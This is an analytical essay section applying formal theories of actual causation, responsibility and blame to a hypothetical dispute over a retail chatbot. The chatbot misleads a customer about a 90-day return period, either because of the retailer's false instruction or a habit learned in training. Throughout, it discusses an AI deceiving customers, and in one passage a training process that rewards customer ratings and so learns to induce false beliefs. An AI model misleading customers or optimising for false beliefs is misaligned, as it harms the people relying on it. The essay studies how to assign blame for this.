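The experiments on human judgment used short stories that specified who the parties were and what each had done. In a real dispute, an assessor has to decide these things when building the causal model, and those decisions can change a company's score from 0 to 1. Halpern and Pearl warned in 2001 that much depends on the choice of variables, and that they had no general theory of how to choose them.

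### How much detail to include

The backup case has two variables that the either-enough case lacks, SI and ST, which record whether the instruction or the trained habit produced the statement. An analyst who leaves them out has to write S = I or (T and not I), which is equivalent to S = T or I, the equation for the either-enough case. The retailer's degree of responsibility then falls from 1 to 1/2 and the developer's rises from 0 to 1/2, although nothing about the chatbot has changed. Chockler and Halpern likewise give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in a model that contains only the throws and the bottle, and 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit.

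Their repair, which requires settings to be "allowable", removes this difference. Once the analyst excludes settings in which Billy throws and misses, or in which the habit does not operate although the instruction is absent, Suzy and the retailer each score 1/2 in both the simple and the detailed model. But the developer's score still drops from 1/2 to 0 when the analyst adds those variables, because excluding settings cannot turn a non-cause into a cause.

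The choice also affects degrees of blame. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy considers four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, both rocks will hit it together, hers will hit first, or Billy will not throw. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8. If Billy's miss is not allowable, her degree of responsibility in the third situation drops to 1/2, and so does her degree of blame.

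*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives a rule for when the extra detail belongs in the model. To claim that one factor was the cause and preempted another, a modeler must include a variable whose value depends on which factor was the cause. If A and B both shot at a victim, the variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. A developer's lawyer would need similar evidence, such as a phrase in the chatbot's reply that appears only in the retailer's instructions. Without it, the lawyer cannot justify claiming that SI = 1 and ST = 0, and the simpler model gives each company 1/2.

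Beckers's 2025 definition avoids the choice in principle, because it derives its simplified models from the true, fully detailed one. But nobody can yet write down such a model of how a large language model's learned tendencies and instructions produce a sentence.

### Causes that appear and disappear

Adding variables can also make an irrelevant factor count as a cause. Suppose the shop's chatbot uses a serif typeface, which makes no difference to what customers believe. An analyst adds a variable X for whether the customer's browser can display other typefaces. It can, so X = 1. If X were 0 and the shop had used another typeface, the customer could not have read the reply and would not have formed her false belief. Her belief therefore depends on the serif typeface when X is set to 0. Because this one change makes the typeface decisive, it scores 1/2, the same as the developer's training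 in the either-enough case.

This follows a construction in Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014). He proves that under the 2005 form of the definition, an analyst can keep adding variables so that an event alternates forever between being a cause and not being one, while the relations among the original variables stay the same. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) gives a small engineering example, in which an event in a doorbell model stops being a cause once the model gains a variable that merely combines two others.

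Halpern's answer relies on *normality*. A contingency counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. Browsers that cannot display ordinary typefaces are abnormal, so the typeface is not a cause. He proves that if it is also abnormal for an added variable to depart from its own equation, new variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but cannot then turn it back into a cause. The silent habit departs from the equation for ST, so this assumption also gives a general reason for calling the habit not allowable.

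Halpern and Hitchcock concede that normality gives the analyst a dangerous amount of freedom. An analyst can make any causal claim false by ranking what happened as more normal than every contingency that supports the claim. In the either-enough case, suppose a model without the habit is even rarer than a dishonest retailer. Each factor is decisive only when the other is absent, so testing either one means comparing what happened with a situation that has neither the habit nor the false instruction. That situation is less normal than what happened, so neither company's conduct would be a cause of the false belief.

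Their defence is that psychologists have learned a good deal about what people treat as normal, which includes what usually happens, what morality requires, what an institution's policy allows, and how a thing is supposed to work. In one experiment, a department allowed administrative assistants but not professors to take pens, and people were more likely to say that the professor caused the problem by taking a pen than that an assistant did. A returns chatbot is supposed to give the shop's real policy, so the habit is abnormal by the standard of proper function even if every chatbot has it. It would then be normal by the standard of frequency, so the analyst still has to decide which standard applies.

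*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces the yes-or-no test with weights. In one example, someone drops a match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another version, the match falls 200 feet away and sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. An analyst who gives freak circumstances little weight will score the person lower in the squirrel version. The typeface would likewise score close to 0 instead of 1/2. Weights are more sensible than a cut-off, but the analyst has to supply them.

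### Repeating the instruction

Suppose the false return period appears in both the chatbot's standing instructions (I) and a product sheet that the chatbot reads (J), and that either of them, or the trained habit (T), would be enough. The equation is S = T or I or J. Each factor becomes decisive only after the other two are changed, so each scores 1/3, down from 1/2 for T and I in the either-enough case. By repeating the lie, the retailer has lowered both the developer's score and the score of its own instruction. If it put the false period in nine places, each of those places and the trained habit would score 1/10.

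This calculation assumes that I and J are independent, for example because the retailer wrote the instructions and a supplier wrote the product sheet. If one manager at the retailer decided on both, the model should have a variable D for that decision, with I = D and J = D. Setting D to 0 removes both sentences in one change, so the training scores 1/2 again. The decision also scores 1/2, because only the training has to change to make it decisive. Each sentence still scores 1/3, so an assessor judging the retailer should score its decision rather than the sentences.

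A retailer might also try to pass off one sentence as two instructions. Halpern and Hitchcock rule this out by requiring that variables in a model not be logically related. In their example, "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't be separate variables because she can't do the second without the first. "The instructions give more than 30 days" and "the instructions give 90 days" can't be separate variables either, for the same reason.

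### How many agents is a company?

Shapley shares depend on how the assessor counts agents. When both factors are needed, the AI system could have refused, and costs are set to zero, the system, the developer and the retailer each get 1/3 of the blame. The assessor could instead treat the retailer's marketing and legal departments as separate agents.

| Retailer | AI system | Developer | Retailer in total |
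|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two departments, either can withdraw the instruction | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two departments, both must agree to withdraw it | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

If either department could have withdrawn the instruction, four agents could each have prevented the false belief alone, so each gets 1/4. If both had to agree, the departments make prevention possible only when they are the first two to join the group, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders and gives them 1/6 between them. A retailer could therefore halve its share by requiring two departments to approve every change to the chatbot.

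An assessor can prevent this by dividing the blame in two stages, first among the companies and the AI system, and then within each company. The retailer then gets 1/3 of the blame however it organises itself. This method requires a way to decide which people belong to the same agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a predictive test for whether a group can be treated as one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. When each country followed its median voter, treating it as one agent predicted the effect of changes in citizens' preferences with 89% less error than assuming no effect. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% higher than assuming no effect. By this test, a retailer with an orderly approval process is one agent, but a retailer where anybody on shift can rewrite the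 instructions may not be. The test is useful for predicting what a company will do but unsuitable for assigning blame, because a company should not escape being judged as a whole by being disorganised. For disputes between companies, it seems better to follow the law and treat each company as one party.

### What exactly is the outcome?

Suppose the customer comes to believe in the 90 days only if she reads at least three misleading statements, and the chatbot makes five. Two statements must be removed before any of the other three is decisive, so each scores 1/3. If the chatbot had made only three, each would have scored 1, so each statement's score falls as the number of misleading statements rises above three. Scoring the decision also solves this problem. If one instruction produced all five statements, removing it removes them all, so the instruction scores 1.

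Belief comes in degrees, which creates a different problem. Suppose she starts 10% confident that the limit is 90 days, each statement adds 15 percentage points, and she ends up 85% confident. Each statement's score then depends on how the assessor describes the outcome.

| Outcome | Statements needed | Score of each statement |
|---|---|---|
| She is more than 20% confident | 1 | 1/5 |
| She is more than 50% confident | 3 | 1/3 |
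| She is more than 80% confident | 5 | 1 |

One could avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the change in confidence, which is 15 points per statement in every row. *A Computationally Feasible Framework* allows such continuous outcomes, although the analyst has to supply a function that says how much each change matters. If the outcome of interest is something the customer did, Halpern and Hitchcock's advice on the values of variables helps. They describe a stuck door that opens only if its owner gives it a solid push. Two values for the push are enough to model the door, but if any push sets off a burglar alarm, the model needs a third. Similarly, if the customer stops comparing shops when she is 20% confident and buys the coat at 50%, the model of her belief needs both thresholds.

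True statements can also mislead. The chatbot might say that the shop accepts returns for 90 days on selected items, when the coat is not one of them. The running example cannot represent this, because S stands for a false statement and B = S. Redefining S as "a statement that misled her" would not help, because S = 1 would then logically imply B = 1, and no intervention could set S to 1 and B to 0. A better model gives S a separate value for each thing the chatbot might say. Experiments can then test which of these statements leave customers with a false belief.

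### The customer who could have checked

Let C = 1 mean that the customer did not look up the return period on the shop's website, and let B = S and C. If she had checked, she would have had no false belief, so her failure to check has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the either-enough case, the training and the instruction still score 1/2 each, so the customer scores twice as high as either of the companies that misled her. The Shapley value gives her 2/3 of the blame and each company 1/6, because she could have prevented the false belief by herself, while the companies could have done so only together.

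The best reply here appeals to normality. In a hospital example that Halpern and Hitchcock take from the philosopher Ned Hall, a patient stays ill because nobody treats him. One doctor was assigned to him, but any of 99 others could have given him the medicine. Normally only the assigned doctor would treat him, so only that doctor's omission is a cause. Customers do not normally check one part of a shop's website against another, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case saw no reason they should have to. Under that norm, the customer's failure to check is not a cause. It could be one if she were a professional buyer whose job included reading suppliers' terms.

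### Training is not an event in the conversation

An instruction is text that the chatbot receives before a conversation. Training determines how the chatbot responds to that text, so in a causal model it shapes the equation for S. The definitions of cause apply only to values of variables, so an equation cannot be a cause. The running example therefore includes a variable T, whose value determines which equation applies to S. In the both-needed case, for instance, S = I when T = 1 and S = 0 when T = 0.

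T reduces many decisions about data, rewards and tests to a single yes or no. It also does not record where a misleading strategy came from, and Shkolnikov argues that the model's behaviour alone does not show this. The most serious difficulty is that T = 0 has no obvious meaning. So far it has stood for a model without the harmful trait, but the developer had other options, and the developer's score depends on which ones the analyst includes.

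Halpern and Hitchcock show why with a story in which a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march. The soldiers would obey the major if the orders conflicted. A causal model in which each officer either gives that order or gives none cannot represent the major's priority, so each officer's variable needs a third value for giving a different order. The developer resembles the major if it could have trained the AI to state the documented return period whatever the retailer's instructions said. This was probably possible, since GPT-5.5 made no false claims in KnownLieBench even when its instructions told it to.

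For each alternative to what the developer did, the table gives the developer's degree of responsibility in two cases. The last column gives δ, the increase in the probability of the false belief, which is the same in both cases. As before, the developer expects a false instruction with probability 0.05.

| What the developer could have done | Either-enough | Backup | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the habit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.95 |
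| Train the model to refuse false instructions too | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not release it, leaving the retailer with no chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not release it, so that the retailer uses a rival's obedient model without the habit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Run tests with a 60% chance of finding the habit, and remove it if found | 1/2 or 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

In the backup case, the developer's score rises from 0 to 1 if training the model to refuse is added as an alternative. The habit still had no effect, but a model trained to refuse would not have made the false statement, so the developer's choice of training passes the but-for test. The developer's excuse therefore holds only if the developer could not have trained such a model, or if the assessor has a reason to leave that option out.

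The degree of responsibility for skipping the tests depends on whether they would have found the habit. If they would have missed it, skipping them did not cause the false belief, and the degree is 0. δ averages over both possibilities. Testing would lower the probability of the false belief from 1 to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43, so δ is 0.57.

Representing the option of not releasing the AI model also requires a change to S. If its only values are "the chatbot says 90 days" and "the chatbot says 30 days", both presuppose a chatbot. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same fault in a causal model of a man's death just before his 80th birthday. If the only possible outcomes are that he dies then or goes on living, his birth cannot count as a cause in the model, because neither outcome makes sense if he was never born. S needs a third value, for no reply.

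Norms could shorten the list of alternatives. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that if a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the crash and not the belt. A legal limit on how often a chatbot may invent policies would similarly show which alternatives developers were supposed to take. Where no such limit exists, the assessor has to decide what good training would have been.

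### One model, many conversations

A retailer's instruction affects only its own customers, while one round of training affects the customers of every business that uses the model. The measures score one outcome at a time, and which company scores higher can depend on how broadly that outcome is defined.

Suppose misleading a customer requires both the training and a false instruction from her retailer, and 5 of 100 retailers write such an instruction. For one particular customer's false belief, the training and her retailer's instruction each score 1. For the outcome that at least one customer is misled, the training still scores 1, but each of the five retailers scores only 1/5, because the other four would have to be honest before its own instruction made a difference.

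Blameworthiness varies even more. Suppose the habit misleads one customer in 1,000, a model without it would mislead nobody, and the chatbot talks to a million customers. The developer's δ is 0.001 for each customer but almost exactly 1 for the outcome that somebody is misled. The number of false beliefs the developer should expect, about 1,000, is more informative than either figure, and an assessor can get it by adding up δ over all the customers.

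The cost discount does not add up in the same way. If retraining costs 60 and N is 100, the formula multiplies each customer's 0.001 by 0.4, and the total falls from 1,000 to 400. But this counts the full cost of retraining once for every customer, when the developer would have paid it only once. Spread over a million customers, the cost would barely reduce the total. The assessor should therefore compare the whole cost with the whole harm. This is already difficult for one company, and comparing costs between companies adds to the difficulty.

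### Giving mechanisms their own variables

Kenton and colleagues' mechanism variables, which specify how each ordinary variable depends on its causes, can represent training more systematically. The training belongs in the mechanism for S, and the retailer's general policy on what to tell its chatbot belongs in the mechanism for I.

They distinguish the two kinds of variable by whether an intervention is repeated. An ordinary intervention changes one conversation after all learning has finished, so nobody can adapt to it. A mechanism intervention changes every conversation, so the people and systems involved can adapt. The model may therefore contain links from one mechanism to another, whereas causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent.

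This can change a score. Suppose the developer adapted the model for the retailer by training it on the retailer's past conversations, and the model learned its habit from replies that followed the false instruction. In the either-enough case, deleting the instruction from one conversation leaves the habit in place, so the instruction scores 1/2. But if the retailer had never used the instruction, the model would not have learned the habit and the customer would have heard the true limit, so the retailer's policy of using it scores 1.

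The links can also reveal what a training process is optimising. Suppose it rewards replies that customers rate highly, and customers give higher ratings when they wrongly believe the return period is generous. An experimenter could make the ratings independent of what customers believe, then change how the chatbot's replies affect those beliefs. If the training process still responds to the change, it was optimising for the beliefs themselves; if it no longer responds, the beliefs were only a means to high ratings. This would be good evidence about a developer's aims, but it would require retraining the model under each set of conditions.

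MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that this method does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example of a mouse that moves towards cheese, the method finds an agent when the analyst labels some variables as mechanisms, but finds none in essentially the same model without those labels. An analyst could therefore decide by labelling alone whether a developer's training process counts as making decisions.

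"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proposes a measure that needs no labels. It calculates how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores the maximum, 0.69. This score may also change if the analyst replaces a yes-or-no variable with a finer one, and it may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something that nobody measured. It describes only the situations in which researchers observed the system. Neither method determines which alternative training to use for comparison, or how to count one training run that affects a million customers.

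### Feedback from use to training

If a developer retrains its model on replies that customers liked, the chatbot's statements affect its later training. The equations T = S and S = T have two solutions, one with both variables at 0 and one with both at 1. The context no longer determines what happens, and the definitions of cause used so far do not apply, because they assume the equations contain no loops.

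The usual remedy is to give each variable a date. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "forest fire", he goes if and only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if and only if he goes, which is a contradiction. Separate variables for a May fire and a June fire remove the contradiction.

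Suppose the chatbot's model has no habit of saying 90 days in the first year, but the retailer instructs it to. Customers like the answer, and the developer retrains the model on popular replies, which gives it the habit. In the second year the retailer deletes the instruction, but the chatbot still says 90 days. The first-year instruction has a degree of responsibility of 1 for what a second-year customer believes, because without it the model would not have learned the habit. The developer's decision to retrain the model this way also scores 1. If other shops use the retrained model, the retailer's deleted instruction also scores 1 for misleading their customers.

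This is harsh on the retailer, but its degrees of blame and responsibility can be much lower. If the retailer saw only a 1% chance that its conversations would shape a later model in this way, its degree of blame is 0.01. Its degree of responsibility also falls if many businesses contributed. Suppose the model acquires the habit when at least 100 retailers supply such replies, and 500 do so. The contributions of 400 others would have to change before the outcome depended on any one retailer's, so each retailer's degree of responsibility is 1/401. The developer's degree of responsibility for deciding to retrain on the replies is still 1.

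Dates do not remove every loop. Developers may train models to obey false instructions because businesses want obedient models, while businesses write false instructions because the models obey. Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanisms, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that such a model can have several solutions, each with its own ordinary causal model. In this example, one solution is the both-needed case and another has no dishonesty. In the dishonest solution, both companies have a degree of responsibility of 1, but this does not reflect that they could have ended up in the honest one. Group blameworthiness handles this better because it compares what happened with what the companies could have achieved by coordinating.

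### How many disputes do the criteria settle?

Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect their criteria to single out one correct model. They want a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident to be able to justify their model, and the opposing lawyer to know which objections to it are fair. The table applies their criteria to the disputes about the chatbot.

| Dispute | What the criteria require | Result |
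|---|---|---|
| Did the instruction or the habit produce the statement? | A variable that shows which | Settled, given evidence of the route |
| Is there one instruction or two? | No logically related variables | Settled only for two descriptions of one sentence |
| Is the retailer one agent or several? | Nothing | Open |
| How confident must the customer be? | Enough values to show what depends on her confidence | Open unless a particular decision matters |
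| Should the customer have checked? | A defensible view of what is normal | Open if norms conflict |
| What else could the developer have done? | A value for each relevant alternative | Narrowed |
| Did earlier use create the habit? | Separate variables for each period | Settled, given training records |

The criteria can settle two of the seven disputes, the one about the route and the one about earlier use. In both, the assessor needs evidence that the companies may not want to hand over. The other five depend at least partly on how companies should organise themselves, what customers should have to check and how much care developers owe. No rule for choosing variables can answer these questions about people's duties.

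Halpern considers the dependence on a causal model an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model best describes the world, as lawyers already do. This is a fair defence if the assessor publishes the model with the score. An assessor could also calculate the score under every causal model that meets the criteria and report the range. In the both-needed case, the developer's degree of responsibility for the customer's false belief is 1 in every causal model whose alternatives include training the AI to refuse. In the backup case, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so an assessor who reported only one number would hide the main point in dispute.
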